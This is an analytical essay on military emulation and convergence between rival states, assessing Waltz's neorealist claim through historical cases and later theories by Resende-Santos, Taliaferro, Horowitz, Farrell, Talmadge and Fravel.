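# Military emulation and convergence between rival states under security competition

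## The claim that competition makes rival states alike

Military emulation is one state's deliberate copying of another's weapons, organisation, doctrine or methods. Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon's army after he routed its own in 1806. France borrowed from Prussia after losing the war of 1870, and by the 1880s the two shared much of their military organisation. Scholars of international relations disagree about why this happens and how far it can go. One well-known answer is that competition itself makes rivals alike. On this view, any state that fears for its security adopts whatever works for its competitors, whether it is ruled by a parliament, a monarch or a single party.

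The claim that competition makes rival states alike is part of neorealism, a theory that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from the absence of a world government, which he calls anarchy. A state has no police to call when it is attacked, so it must defend itself and watch what its rivals can do, whatever they say they intend. Waltz argues that anarchy and the distribution of power among the leading states explain the broad pattern of international politics, and he deliberately leaves regimes, cultures and national histories out of the explanation. *Notes on Waltz*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likens his method to that of Hobbes in *Leviathan*, who drew very large conclusions about government from a few premises about people. The theory implies that states should act more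 alike than their domestic differences would suggest.

### Waltz's argument and his military examples

Waltz's argument that competition makes states alike takes up only a few pages of the book (124 to 128), and he offers it as a test of his theory. He reasons that if international politics is a competitive realm, states should behave like competitors. What happens to each state depends on how it responds to the others. Because any conflict may lead to the use of force, states compete in the means of force. A state that ignores a practice that works for its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage, so contenders imitate the military innovations of the most capable and ingenious country among them. "Competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors," he writes, and he expects them to become alike in their weapons and even their strategies.

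Waltz's first example is the Prussian general staff, a small corps of officers who drew up mobilisation and campaign plans in peacetime and advised the commanding generals in war. Each year several hundred officers applied to the War Academy in Berlin. About a hundred were admitted, about thirty passed the final examination, and five to eight of those eventually got permanent staff posts. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the staff from 1857, created a separate railway department. Before the war of 1866 he estimated that Prussia could assemble 285,000 men in twenty-five days using five railway lines, while Austria, with only one line, would need forty-five days to assemble 200,000. Prussia beat Austria that summer and France four years later. Waltz says the major continental powers and Japan then quickly imitated the staff system.

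For France and Japan, the dates fit his claim. The French army decided in 1876 to set up courses for staff officers, and Svartman (2016), in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*, lists staff organisation and the return to universal conscription among the important things France took from Germany. Japan, which had been following French models, created an independent general staff on the German pattern in December 1878. But its government had put down the Satsuma rebellion the year before, so the timing may owe as much to that civil war as to fear of foreign powers.

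The other military example is the German battleship fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz won his case for it around 1900 by arguing that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with similar weapons and a similar naval doctrine. Germany had suffered no defeat, and it copied the state it meant to challenge. A school of French naval officers had been recommending a cheaper approach against Britain since the 1880s, using torpedo boats and commerce raiders. Tirpitz knew of this alternative and rejected it, which arguably makes his fleet better evidence for Waltz than the staff system is.

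### Socialization and the Genoa conference

Waltz expects competition to make states alike in more than their arms. They also come to follow common international practices, because refusing puts them at a disadvantage. He calls this socialization. Since anyone who looks for confirming examples can find them, he looks for an unlikely one, a state that conformed although it would have preferred not to, and chooses the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks came to power preaching world revolution, and Trotsky expected to issue some proclamations as foreign minister and then close the ministry. Yet in 1922 the Soviet government sent a delegation to Genoa, where the European powers were discussing economic recovery. Lenin's parting advice to his foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, was "Avoid big words." Chicherin, who dressed and behaved like a diplomat of the old school, came away with an agreement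 with Germany. Waltz concludes that the pressures of competition had affected Soviet behavior.

Lenin's letters to Chicherin from early 1922 support perhaps half of this. The pressure to conform did exist, and Chicherin felt it. In *Message from Chicherin to Lenin*, dated 30 January, Chicherin (1922) warned that the delegation's directives would unquestionably disrupt the conference, and that it would be better not to go than to follow them. Lenin replied on 7 February, in *Letter to G. V. Chicherin on the R.C.P.(B.) C.C. Directives* (published in 1954), accusing him of panic. He said he was not at all afraid of a breakdown, and that isolation, blockade and intervention no longer intimidated the Soviet side. A week later Chicherin complained that he had cursed petty-bourgeois illusions all his life and now had to invent some for the Politburo. In *Letter to G. V. Chicherin and Assignment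 to Secretaries* (published in 1965), Lenin replied that both of them had fought pacifism as a programme for the party, but that nobody had ever ruled out using pacifists "to soften up the enemy, the bourgeoisie".

Lenin did not feel bound by diplomatic manners either. When Italy postponed the conference, he dictated a note by telephone on 25 February (published in 1965) calling for a response in "the most insolent and derisive tone". By 14 March he had come to favour politeness, and he gave his reasons in his *Letter to G. V. Chicherin* (published in full in 1959). The delegation would present a broad pacifist programme along with its commercial proposals, while stating openly that communists had a programme of their own. He expected this to be both "genteel" and sharp, and to help demoralise the other side.

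Waltz could accept nearly all of this, because his claim is about conduct, not belief, and a revolutionary government did go to a capitalist conference with trade proposals and a well-tailored diplomat. But his explanation requires Lenin to have been moved by the danger of staying outside ordinary diplomacy. Lenin explicitly denies fearing that danger, though a leader steadying a nervous subordinate has good reason to sound bolder than he is. The letters seem more to show a government borrowing its opponents' manners for its own ends and dropping them when an insult seemed more useful, which made it only slightly more like them.

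### Britain, the United States and the limits Waltz admits

Neither Britain nor the United States adopted the Prussian staff system after 1870. Waltz sees no problem for his theory in this, because he takes it to show that both states were outside the immediate arena of competition. His explanation rests on a general rule, which he calls testable, that nonconforming states come to conform faster the more involved they are in the system.

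Later events fit the rule loosely. British writers were recommending a general staff on the German model by 1890, and both countries created one in the first decade of the twentieth century, when the British army was turning its attention to a possible war on the Continent. Historians nevertheless describe the British version as distinctly British. Japan fits the rule less well, because it was much further than London from the battlefields of 1866 and 1870, yet it copied within eight years. A defender of Waltz will answer that Japan had its own arena, with Western navies off its coast and China and Russia across the water. That is fair, but by the same reasoning every state has some arena, so applying the rule requires a measure of involvement that does not depend on whether the state later copied.

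Waltz does not expect imitation to make competitors identical. He asks what states will imitate, how quickly and how closely, and admits that his theory gives no precise answer. He also grants that domestic conditions shape what governments do, so defenders of the theory can too easily blame a failure to copy on forces outside it.

These concessions make the claim very hard to refute. If a state faces a dangerous rival and ignores the rival's successful staff system, a defender can say that the state was not deeply enough involved in the competition. If the state adopts half of the system, the defender can say that Waltz never said states would become identical. If it waits thirty years, the defender can say that he set no deadline, and if it never adopts the system, that domestic politics got in the way. Any of these replies may be true in a given case, but a claim compatible with every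 outcome cannot be used to predict which one will occur. Waltz's remedy is to look for hard cases such as the Bolsheviks, but this method is biased because a search for surprising conformity will not find the states that held out and did well. A fairer test would establish how dangerous the rivalry is (from war plans, arms spending or official threat assessments), which practice had visibly succeeded, and how many years count as long enough before checking which states copied it.

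### Copying, coincidence and elimination

Likeness between two armies does not show that either copied the other. In 1860 Prussia was the only great power with a general staff of the kind described above, and by 1914 all the great powers had something similar. This growing likeness is called convergence, whatever its cause. France studied the army that had beaten it and rebuilt its own accordingly, which is emulation. But railways and mass conscription gave every large army the same problem of moving huge numbers of men to a timetable, and some would probably have set up a planning office even if Prussia had never existed, which would be parallel invention. Denmark founded a general staff in January 1808, six years before the Prussian one gained a legal footing, so the idea was clearly in circulation well before Moltke's victories made it famous. Convergence can also happen through selection,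 in which states that fail to adopt successful practices drop out and the survivors look alike. Hanover, for example, sided with Austria in 1866, lost, and was absorbed into Prussia together with its army.

These distinctions are less clear in real cases. *Prussian Military System*, a brief item in an old American newspaper, reports that after 1871 the smaller German states, one after another, handed the direction of their armies to the Prussian king. The Prussian system then spread throughout the empire. Those states neither freely chose a foreign model nor quite ceased to exist.

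Waltz argues that competition makes states alike through elimination and emulation, comparing states to firms, which copy successful competitors or go bankrupt. *Notes on Waltz* objects that states, unlike firms, very rarely go out of existence, so elimination can explain little of their likeness. It adds that unless states must copy to survive, the structure of the system alone does not explain why leaders would copy enough to erase the differences between states. The theory therefore needs an assumption about what leaders want, and Waltz had hoped to avoid assumptions about decision-makers' psychology. João Resende-Santos later refined the theory on this point, while rival schools explain copying by prestige, professional fashion or national habit.

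Even clear emulation seldom produces an exact copy. Svartman, following Resende-Santos, distinguishes emulation from ordinary reform, which needs no foreign model, and describes the result as a hybrid that keeps features of the old organisation. Competition can also make rivals less alike. Prussia created its general staff in response to a French strength, which was that Napoleon's commanders rose by merit. The Prussian reformers could not get rid of well-born but incompetent generals, so they gave each senior commander a trained adviser. Meeting a rival's advantage with a different method is called offsetting, and Waltz says little about it.

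### What can converge

Two rivals may grow alike in one respect and remain very different in another, so a claim of convergence needs to specify what is becoming alike. Hardware is the easiest to observe. A government can buy, capture or photograph a rival's ships and guns, and an outsider can compare the results. Organisation, meaning who commands, trains and promotes whom, is harder to judge, because an army can adopt the name and chart of a general staff without giving it real authority.

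Rival states can converge more in their weapons than in their doctrine, the official principles for how forces are to be used. Tirpitz built battleships like Britain's but for a different purpose. The Royal Navy meant to command the sea, while he planned a smaller fleet mainly to deter a British attack by threatening heavy losses.

Rival states can also converge in their willingness to take risks, meaning the chance of accident, failure or war that a government will accept to avoid falling behind. Waltz does not list this among the things that states imitate, and it can converge without any copying. Moltke's railway figures illustrate this. An army that needs forty-five days to assemble, facing one that needs twenty-five, has a strong reason to start mobilising earlier and on weaker evidence that war is coming. The faster side, knowing this, has less time to wait and see. Both governments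 may end up accepting a higher chance of an unnecessary war without wanting to or learning it from each other. Similar weapons are therefore weak evidence that rivals run similar risks, which an observer has to judge from what governments do when caution would mean giving something up.

### What "regardless of regime" would mean

Waltz plainly intended the theory to cover democracies. In an article written after the Cold War, he rejected the argument that the spread of democracy was making realism obsolete. A test of whether the theory holds for emulation would compare democracies and autocracies that face similar danger and have similar adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility to take up an innovation. If regime type makes no difference, both should be equally likely to copy a practice that has visibly worked, take about as long to do so, and end up about as close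 to the original. A rival democracy and autocracy should also grow alike as fast as two rival autocracies do. It would count against the claim if one kind of regime consistently lagged or regularly left out a particular part of the model.

A weaker version holds only that every kind of regime moves in the same direction under pressure, each at its own speed. This is much easier to satisfy, and evidence for it does not establish the stronger version. The states that copied the Prussian general staff fit the weaker version well, since they included a republic, several monarchies and Japan's new imperial government. They fit the stronger version less well, because they did not all copy the Prussian staff's unusual freedom from political control. Japan did, leaving its army ministry with only administration, while republican France kept its staff under the minister of war. Two countries prove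 little, but they suggest that regime type may affect which parts of a model a state copies, even where it does not affect whether the state copies it.

Regime type is also hard to separate from the other conditions in any such comparison. If one-party states find it easier to raise money for arms, then comparing only states with equal budgets hides part of the regime's effect. Causation can also run from military organization to regime type. Japan's independent general staff removed the army from unified civilian control in 1878, and the country adopted a constitution on Prussian lines eleven years later. An observer comparing Japan and Germany in 1900 would have seen similar regimes with similar staffs, and might easily have missed that Japan's staff predated its constitution.

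## Theories of when states copy and when they do not

Waltz left open whom a threatened state will copy, how soon, and how much it will copy. Most later theories keep his premise that states copy to be safe, and add a condition that a state must meet before it can do so. Others drop the premise. In these, armies copy to look modern and respectable, or rulers refuse to copy because an effective army might overthrow them.

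### Copying the latest victor

Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, stays closest to Waltz. In his theory, a government that feels threatened and means to rely on its own resources instead of on allies can invent a new way of fighting, copy a foreign one, or enlarge the forces it already has. Invention is slow and may fail, while copying lets a state adopt a method that another state has already tested. The most convincing test is a major war, so Resende-Santos expects threatened states to copy the system with "proven effectiveness", in practice that of the latest great-power victor. In his account, the size of the threat determines when they begin and how much they change, and regime type plays no part.

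Resende-Santos's theory, unlike Waltz's, could clearly be proved wrong. A badly threatened state that copied a loser would count against it, and so would a safe state that rebuilt its whole army on a foreign model. Japan's turn from French to German models, which began with its general staff in 1878 and reached the rest of the army in the 1880s, fits his theory. Colin Elman, another political scientist in this tradition, adds conditions that Resende-Santos emphasizes less. According to *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese article on military emulation, Elman holds that a state's response also depends on how good its information about the new practice is, how likely it thinks war is, and how intense it expects that war to be.

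A victory does not show why the winning army won, so other states have difficulty knowing what to copy. In 1870 Prussia had its general staff, its railway plans, steel breech-loading guns and a large advantage in numbers, while the French infantry had the better rifle. A foreign officer could credit Prussia's victory to whichever of these advantages he already favoured. Resende-Santos reasonably answers that a government unable to tell which part mattered has good reason to copy the whole system. But this makes his prediction strongest for wholesale reform and weak for the ordinary case in which an army copies only one or two things.

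Barry Posen, in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993), examines how one military innovation, the mass army, changed the societies that adopted it. Revolutionary France raised conscript armies so large that it could replace heavy losses and keep fighting, and its rivals had to match them. They also needed motivated soldiers, because men in loose formations often fought out of their officers' sight, and as armies grew more complicated, soldiers had to be able to read. Posen argues that governments therefore promoted schooling and nationalism for military purposes. On his account, nationalism spread through Europe partly because the mass army did, and states that copied the army also made their societies more alike.

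Prussia's monarchy, desperate after losing to a revolutionary army, took the political risk of raising a citizen militia, the Landwehr, to fight Napoleon in 1813. In 1819, with the danger gone, the king put the militia under closer control by the regular army, and the war minister who had championed it resigned. Posen's argument can explain the timing, but it doesn't fully explain why the king curbed the militia, the force that a monarch had most reason to fear.

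The main problem with Posen's argument is that schools and nationalism had other causes. Britain made elementary schooling compulsory in 1880 while keeping a volunteer army, and industrial employers everywhere wanted workers who could read. The mass army itself may owe less to imitation than he supposes. Railways let states move and feed armies of millions, and every industrial state acquired railways. Weapons that could deliver explosives over long distances later made such armies less useful, and states gave them up. If transport and weapons drove the rise and fall of the mass army, much of the similarity between European armies came from states responding separately to the same technology.

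### State power and the choice to copy

Neoclassical realists keep Waltz's external pressures but argue that domestic institutions determine how a state responds to them. In *State building for future wars*, Taliaferro (2006) observes that even vulnerable states often copy late or unevenly. He attributes this to differences in state power, meaning a government's ability to extract and mobilise resources from its own society. That ability depends on the state's institutions and on nationalism and ideology. Two governments may therefore see the same danger and want the same army when only one can raise the taxes and recruits to build it.

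The clearest contrast in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro 2012) is between China and Japan, which both faced Western imperialism in the mid-nineteenth century. The Qing dynasty, with rebellions at home, could not mobilise enough resources to defend itself. Between 1862 and 1874, provincial leaders tried to reform the military and create an arms industry while also strengthening traditional Confucian government, but China's relative decline continued. In Japan, the arrival of an American squadron in 1853 discredited the shogunate. Samurai from two domains overthrew it in 1867–68, and the new leaders spent twenty years methodically copying European military, political and technological practices.

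But the shogunate was also weak when the threat arrived. Japan's new rulers built a strong state, with a national tax and conscription, while copying Europe. Japan's capacity in 1890 was therefore partly a result of emulation, and using it to explain why emulation succeeded is close to circular. A better test would use tax receipts or administrative reach from before the reform, and by that measure the two countries would look less different in 1850 than in 1890.

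The later version of the theory predicts a state's behavior from its power and the external threat it faces. Under high threat, a strong state should copy what has worked elsewhere, while a weak one will try to copy but have difficulty. Under low threat, a strong state is free to innovate, and a weak one will keep doing what it does. In the 2006 article, which is less definite, external vulnerability gives a state reason either to copy the leading powers or to counter them through innovation. If two strong states are hostile to each other, both should copy under the later version, but under the earlier one they may just as well diverge.

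### Russia's reform of 2008

*From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol 2022) applies this framework to Russia. Russian governments attempted large military reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003, but only the reform that began in 2008 transformed the forces inherited from the Soviet Union. Dall'Agnol argues that this transformation required three conditions at the same time: a high external threat, a state able to extract resources, and a recent event that showed Russia's army to be ineffective.

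He usefully defines threat in advance. Russia faced a high threat if another power might become able to destroy its nuclear forces before they could retaliate. By that standard, Russia was safe in the 1990s. The danger rose after December 2001, when the United States announced it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and again from 2003, when it took up the idea of fast long-range strikes with conventional weapons. Together, missile defence and precise conventional weapons might let the United States attempt a disarming strike without using nuclear weapons first.

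State capacity rose over the same years. In the 1990s business magnates and regional leaders had taken over much of the state's revenue and authority, and in 1998 a fall in commodity prices exposed its narrow tax base. Vladimir Putin's government then reorganised tax collection around the most profitable industries, took back control of firms in strategic sectors and subordinated the regions to Moscow. Oil and gas prices helped, but Dall'Agnol insists the government would have gained little from them without these changes.

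By the mid-2000s Russia faced a high threat and had the means to respond. Taliaferro's scheme predicts emulation under these conditions, but it happened only in part, if at all. Dall'Agnol explains the delay by the lack of a visible failure before the war with Georgia in August 2008. Russia won that war in five days, but its forces performed badly enough to discredit the old organisation. Bad performance alone was not enough to bring reform. The first Chechen war of 1994–96 had been a disaster for the army, but no successful reform followed because the state was weak and the threat, as Dall'Agnol measures it, was low.

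Russia's military reform followed an American model, which Dall'Agnol traces to the precision weapons, sensors and computer networks that the United States developed after Vietnam and used against Iraq in 1991. Russia cut personnel, replaced large formations with smaller brigades and invested in networked command and reconnaissance. In 2012 it founded an Advanced Research Foundation to rival DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. Its armaments programme aimed to modernise 70 percent of its equipment by 2020, and the share rose from about 16 percent in 2012 to 68.5 percent in 2020. Much of the modernised equipment was of Soviet design with new components. Russia also adapted the American model to its own army, keeping conscription and partly returning to divisions because it still expected to fight large armies.

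Russia in the 1990s does not fit Dall'Agnol's definition of offsetting, though he classes it that way. Following Resende-Santos, he defines offsetting as a build-up in quantity, with more troops, arms and money. Russia was not building up. It relied on its nuclear arsenal to make up for weak conventional forces, which is offsetting in the more usual sense of meeting a rival's strength by different and cheaper means. The years from 2001 to 2008, which he describes as "asymmetric emulation", also look like offsetting. The weapons were meant to keep a stronger attacker out of a region, and Russia favoured them because its industry was good at making them and they cost less than the Western technology they would disrupt. On this reading, Russia offset American superiority for about seventeen years and then began to copy the United States. For seven of those years, it offset under conditions in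 which the theory predicts copying.

Dall'Agnol's third condition closes that gap, but he has one country, three periods and three conditions, so almost any factor that changed in 2008 would fit as well. The response also doesn't match the threat well, since brigades and battlefield networks do little directly to protect nuclear missiles, and most of the writers he cites think the reform prepared Russia for local wars on its southern border. He answers that stronger conventional forces gave Moscow something to use before threatening nuclear war. This is plausible, though a Russian planner worried about the Caucasus would have wanted many of the same things.

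Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, three weeks after Dall'Agnol submitted his article, tested the claim that the reform had succeeded. The invading army's poor coordination and supply in the first months suggested that it had copied equipment and formations more completely than the training that went with them. *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (2025) uses the invasion to question the common neoclassical realist assumption that a state able to extract more resources turns them directly into a better military. Corruption can drain the money, or the state can spend it on things its army does not know how to use.

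The effect of regime type is hard to judge from the Russian case because the state became both more capable and more autocratic as Putin centralised power. Taliaferro's theory attributes the result to the increase in state capacity and treats the growing autocracy as incidental, but one country's history cannot separate the two.

### Money and organisational change

Neoclassical realists ask what kind of state can copy, whereas Michael Horowitz starts with what an innovation requires of states that want to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that two requirements govern how a new way of fighting spreads once other states know about it. Financial intensity is the money needed to adopt it, and organisational capital is the ability to absorb the changes it forces on recruitment, training and operations. His adoption-capacity theory predicts different patterns of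 copying for different innovations.

Nuclear weapons are expensive but disrupt existing forces comparatively little, so Horowitz expects rich states to acquire them first and others to follow as the cost falls. He also notes that many states able to build them chose the protection of an American alliance instead. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to learn a new way of operating. Most navies have therefore declined to copy them and prefer submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a fraction of the price. Horowitz thus explains, as Waltz does not, why states under the same pressure might offset an innovation instead of copying it. If he is right, expensive and disruptive innovations make a few rich states more alike and lead other states to develop different forces.

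The theory also helps explain Tirpitz's fleet. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own. Horowitz observes that new naval powers such as Germany gained from this after an initial period of inferiority, because they had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon. Being established can therefore be a disadvantage, and his most extreme example is suicide bombing, which costs almost no money but demands a great deal of an organisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did.

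The suicide-attack example has drawn the most damaging criticism. Horowitz used a group's age to measure its flexibility, reasoning that older groups are more set in their ways. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted age from a group's founding to 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as old. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after 11 September 2001, and many of those may have formed because they already wanted to use the tactic. More generally, he did not separate groups that could not adopt the tactic from groups that saw no use for it. Gilli and Gilli suggest that groups facing heavily armoured enemies have more reason to use suicide attacks. Horowitz replies that most such attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles an enemy has does little to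 explain them.

Gilli and Gilli concede that their measure is rough, but their point about motive also applies to states. Most countries without aircraft carriers have no distant sea to control, so their lack of carriers does not show whether their navies are flexible. A test of adoption capacity must first establish that a state had reason to want the innovation. Gilli and Gilli still accept part of the theory, as they think organisational obstacles have slowed the spread of drone warfare.

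"Organisational capital" also explains little about what happens inside an army that tries to copy another. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana 2019) examines this by following officers' careers in Indonesia between 1950 and 1991 and in Japan between 1868 and 1912. The United States trained thousands of Indonesian officers, yet the Indonesian army did not come to resemble the American one. About 16 percent of its 677 generals had any American education or training, and such training did not make a successful career more likely. Washington valued the programme chiefly as a way of fighting communism. The Japanese government hired Western instructors on commercial contracts and so controlled what they taught. Roughly half of 684 Japanese generals and admirals had some background in Western studies, and this background significantly predicted who retired at the highest ranks.

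The percentages are not fully comparable, since "Western studies" is a wider category than American training. Even so, Laksmana argues persuasively that officers who have learned a foreign method will spread it only if their army promotes them. But Japan also faced a much clearer foreign threat than Indonesia, whose army was deeply involved in governing the country, so Resende-Santos's theory could also explain the two cases.

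Horowitz's later article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares artificial intelligence to electricity or the combustion engine, which also have many uses. He notes that militaries had barely begun to make the organisational decisions that would determine the effect of artificial intelligence. Both of his requirements are hard to judge in this case, because a state cannot calculate what adopting a general-purpose technology will require until it has decided how to use it.

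### Copying to look like a proper army

All of these theories assume that states copy what they believe works. Sociologists who study organisations doubt this. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike because those they depend on demand it, because they imitate respected peers when unsure what to do, and because their staff have had the same professional training. This convergence, known as institutional isomorphism, can happen even if the copied practice does not improve performance.

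Theo Farrell applied the idea to armies. His main case, in *Transnational Norms and Military Development* (2001), is Ireland after independence. Irish republicans had fought Britain to a settlement in 1921 with small guerrilla units, yet the new state built a conventional professional army on British lines. Britain was the power most able to invade, and a small conventional army cost more than guerrilla forces and could not have stopped it. Farrell concludes that Irish officers shared an international belief about what a real army looks like.

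He can therefore predict, as neorealists would not, that states in little danger, or with quite different dangers, will still adopt the standard form. He would also expect states to copy most faithfully what outsiders can see, namely uniforms, ranks and organisation charts, and to copy less of what is costly and invisible, such as supply and realistic training. Regime type should make little difference, because dictators and elected governments want recognition equally.

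The Irish case may have a more practical explanation. The new government had a civil war to fight in 1922 and needed regular troops at once. The British model was the easiest to adopt because Britain supplied weapons, many recruits had served in the British army, and the manuals were in English. More generally, it is hard to tell whether a state copies from admiration or from fear, because military prestige usually follows victory. Other states admired the German army after 1871 because it had won, so either motive would have led them to the same model. A state copying from fear should copy faster when danger grows, and should also copy the parts that nobody sees on parade.

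### Rulers who fear their own officers

Caitlin Talmadge most directly challenges the claim that external danger makes regimes behave alike. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), she argues that authoritarian rulers who face a serious threat of a coup adopt practices that waste their country's military power, because an officer corps that can plan and carry out complicated operations can also overthrow them. Rulers who are secure at home and have ambitious aims abroad adopt the effective practices often associated with democracies. Her theory therefore predicts differences among autocracies, some of which should fight as well as any democracy.

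*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2018) specifies practices in promotion, training, command and the management of information. An army built to win promotes officers for competence, trains them hard in large exercises, lets commanders make decisions on the spot and has units share what they know. An army built to prevent coups promotes officers for loyalty, restricts exercises, sends decisions to the capital and keeps units from talking to one another. Each of these precautions makes it harder to organise a plot but also makes it harder for the army to fight.

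Her first pair of cases is North and South Vietnam. South Vietnam had strong external reasons to copy an effective model, with a dangerous enemy next door and American money, equipment and advisers. But its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had survived a coup attempt in 1960 and kept control of his army by dividing its command and favouring loyal officers. At Ap Bac in January 1963, his troops surrounded a guerrilla force but let it escape, despite having helicopters, armoured vehicles and several times as many men. Diem died in a coup that November. North Vietnam was poorer and also a dictatorship, but its communist party had little to fear from its generals, so it could let them train and command effectively.

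The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 shows how military practices can change over time within the same state. Iran's revolutionary government was dismantling an imported military model when the war began. It had purged the shah's American-trained officer corps, and it uncovered a coup plot two months before Iraq invaded. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty and made many battlefield decisions himself, and his army fought poorly for years. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom, and selected units trained for large operations. Those units retook Faw in about two days in April 1988.

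Waltz's defenders can cite that last episode as support, since Iraq adopted more effective methods when it faced defeat, as competition should make states do. Talmadge would reply that this took almost six years of war, and that Saddam changed course only when Iran threatened his rule more than his own officers did. Both descriptions fit the facts. The two sides disagree about how often external danger becomes severe enough, and early enough, to outweigh fear of a coup. South Vietnam suggests that this may not happen at all.

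It is harder to measure a coup threat separately from the ruler's precautions against it. Previous coup attempts and the strength of the ruling party are reasonable indicators, but a dictator who takes many precautions may suffer no coups and so seem safe. Talmadge's article presents its evidence as a plausibility probe, and four countries cannot support much more than that. Still, her account clearly predicts that a ruler who fears his officers will readily buy a rival's tanks and aircraft but refuse the promotion and command practices that make them useful, so the two armies can have similar equipment and fight very differently.

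### Party unity in China

M. Taylor Fravel finds a different domestic condition, party unity, in China, where the army belongs to the Communist Party. China has had nine national military strategies, called strategic guidelines, since 1949. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (2018), Fravel counts those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes, meaning attempts to fight in a new way. China's officers have a reason to change strategy when other countries' wars show that the conduct of warfare has shifted and the existing strategy does not fit. The major changes came when the party was also united, Fravel explains in *Active Defense* (2019).

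Party unity matters because united leaders can leave strategy to senior officers. When leaders are fighting each other, they compete for control of the army, and nobody has the authority or time to rewrite its plans. Chinese officers could see from the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 how fast and destructive armoured warfare had become, but China did not change its strategy until 1980 because the Cultural Revolution and the contest to succeed Mao Zedong had divided the party.

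China's 1993 military strategy drew on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States used precision weapons and air power to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The ground offensive lasted about a hundred hours, although Iraq's army was large and had much equipment similar to China's. China's party leadership had split over economic policy after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and restored its unity at a congress in October 1992. Under the new guidelines, issued within months, the army was to prepare for local wars fought with high technology. As Waltz would expect, China was learning from a potential rival's success, but it first adopted the American view of future war without fully copying the force that had won.

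Fravel's condition of party unity rests on only three major changes in more than sixty years, and unity is easier to recognise in hindsight. Strategy changed without unity in 1964, when Mao personally returned the army to an older plan of luring an invader deep into China while he was turning against much of the party leadership. The condition seems to apply only to changes that require professional officers to work undisturbed.

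The condition may not apply only to party-states. A democracy with a divided legislature may also put off an expensive reform. But elected governments routinely quarrel in public without trying to purge their generals, and officers have far more at stake when a ruling party splits. If Fravel is right, China should respond to foreign wars about as well as other powers when its leaders agree, and much more slowly when they do not. Regime type would then affect when China learns from those wars, while events abroad would determine the direction of change.

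### How often failure destroys a state

Many of these arguments rest on the idea that a state that fails to copy may cease to exist. Tanisha Fazal examined this idea in *State Death* (2007), a study of states that lost their independence after 1816. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but violent state death became very rare after 1945. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. She also finds that buffer states between two rivals were most at risk, so geography strongly affected which states survived.

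Her findings support the objection in *Notes on Waltz* that elimination explains little of the similarity between states, though only for the period after 1945. South Vietnam disappeared in 1975 after failing to build an effective army, but most states with bad armies have survived. Waltz could reply that governments still fear conquest even when it is rare, since they may prepare for an event that happens only once in a century. This reply keeps emulation as an explanation but gives up selection, and it makes the explanation depend on how much leaders fear conquest.

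Leaders may have a more immediate reason to fear defeat, which often brings down a government even though it now seldom ends a state. The shogunate's fall showed this even in 1868. Rulers who expect to lose office after a lost war have a strong motive to copy whatever wins wars. But that motive depends on how rulers lose power, which differs between a democracy, a party-state and a personal dictatorship. A neorealist who answers Fazal this way therefore brings regime type back into the theory.

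Jason Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), questions whether states can work out what wins wars. Major wars are infrequent and have many causes, and both sides usually change their methods between them, so a government has only a handful of cases to learn from and no controls. He adds that historians have often credited the early European empires in Asia and Africa to superior military methods, when these empires were mostly the work of small expeditions that seldom fought in the new European style and depended heavily on local allies and local tolerance. If historians with centuries of hindsight misread the reasons for success, generals at the time were unlikely to have done better. Sharman also notes that many armies went on imitating Western forces after those forces had lost to insurgents, which seems to fit Farrell's account better than Waltz's.

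His argument is strongest for doctrine and whole military systems, where causes are hard to separate. It is weaker for equipment, because an army can find out on a firing range, without fighting a war, that a rival's rifle shoots farther than its own. States might therefore learn reliably about equipment but poorly about nearly everything else, in which case rivals would converge first in their weapons.

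### What each theory predicts

Prussia's imitators fit several of the theories, so telling the theories apart requires less familiar cases. A safe state that rebuilt its army on a foreign model would support Farrell against Resende-Santos. A rich, endangered dictatorship that bought the best foreign weapons but kept promoting incompetent loyalists would support Talmadge against both Resende-Santos and Taliaferro. If two strong rivals responded to the same innovation in opposite ways, only Horowitz's theory and the earlier version of Taliaferro's could readily explain it.

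| Theory | Who copies | What they copy | How fully | Does regime type matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resende-Santos | Threatened states that rely on their own resources | The military system of the latest great-power victor | In proportion to the threat | No |
| Posen | States that face mass armies | Conscription, with the schooling and nationalism that support it | Thoroughly while the danger lasts | Little, though the mass army can unsettle a regime |
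| Taliaferro | Threatened states that can extract resources | Successful practices of the leading states | Late or partially where the state is weak | Only through state power |
| Dall'Agnol | The same states, after their own army has visibly failed | Organisation, technology and doctrine | Partially unless all three conditions hold | Only through state power |
| Horowitz | States with enough money and flexible organisations | Innovations whose demands they can meet | Few adopt what is costly and disruptive; others offset it or seek allies | Only through money and organisation |
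| Laksmana | Armies that promote officers trained in foreign methods | Organisation and doctrine | Thoroughly where the copier controls the teaching and rewards the learners | Not directly |
| Farrell | Any state that wants a respectable army, including safe ones | The standard professional form | Closely in what outsiders can see, loosely elsewhere | No |
| Talmadge | Rulers with ambitious aims abroad and little fear of a coup | Effective promotion, training, command and information practices | Coup-fearing rulers take the hardware and leave the practices | Yes, but the coup threat matters more than democracy or autocracy |
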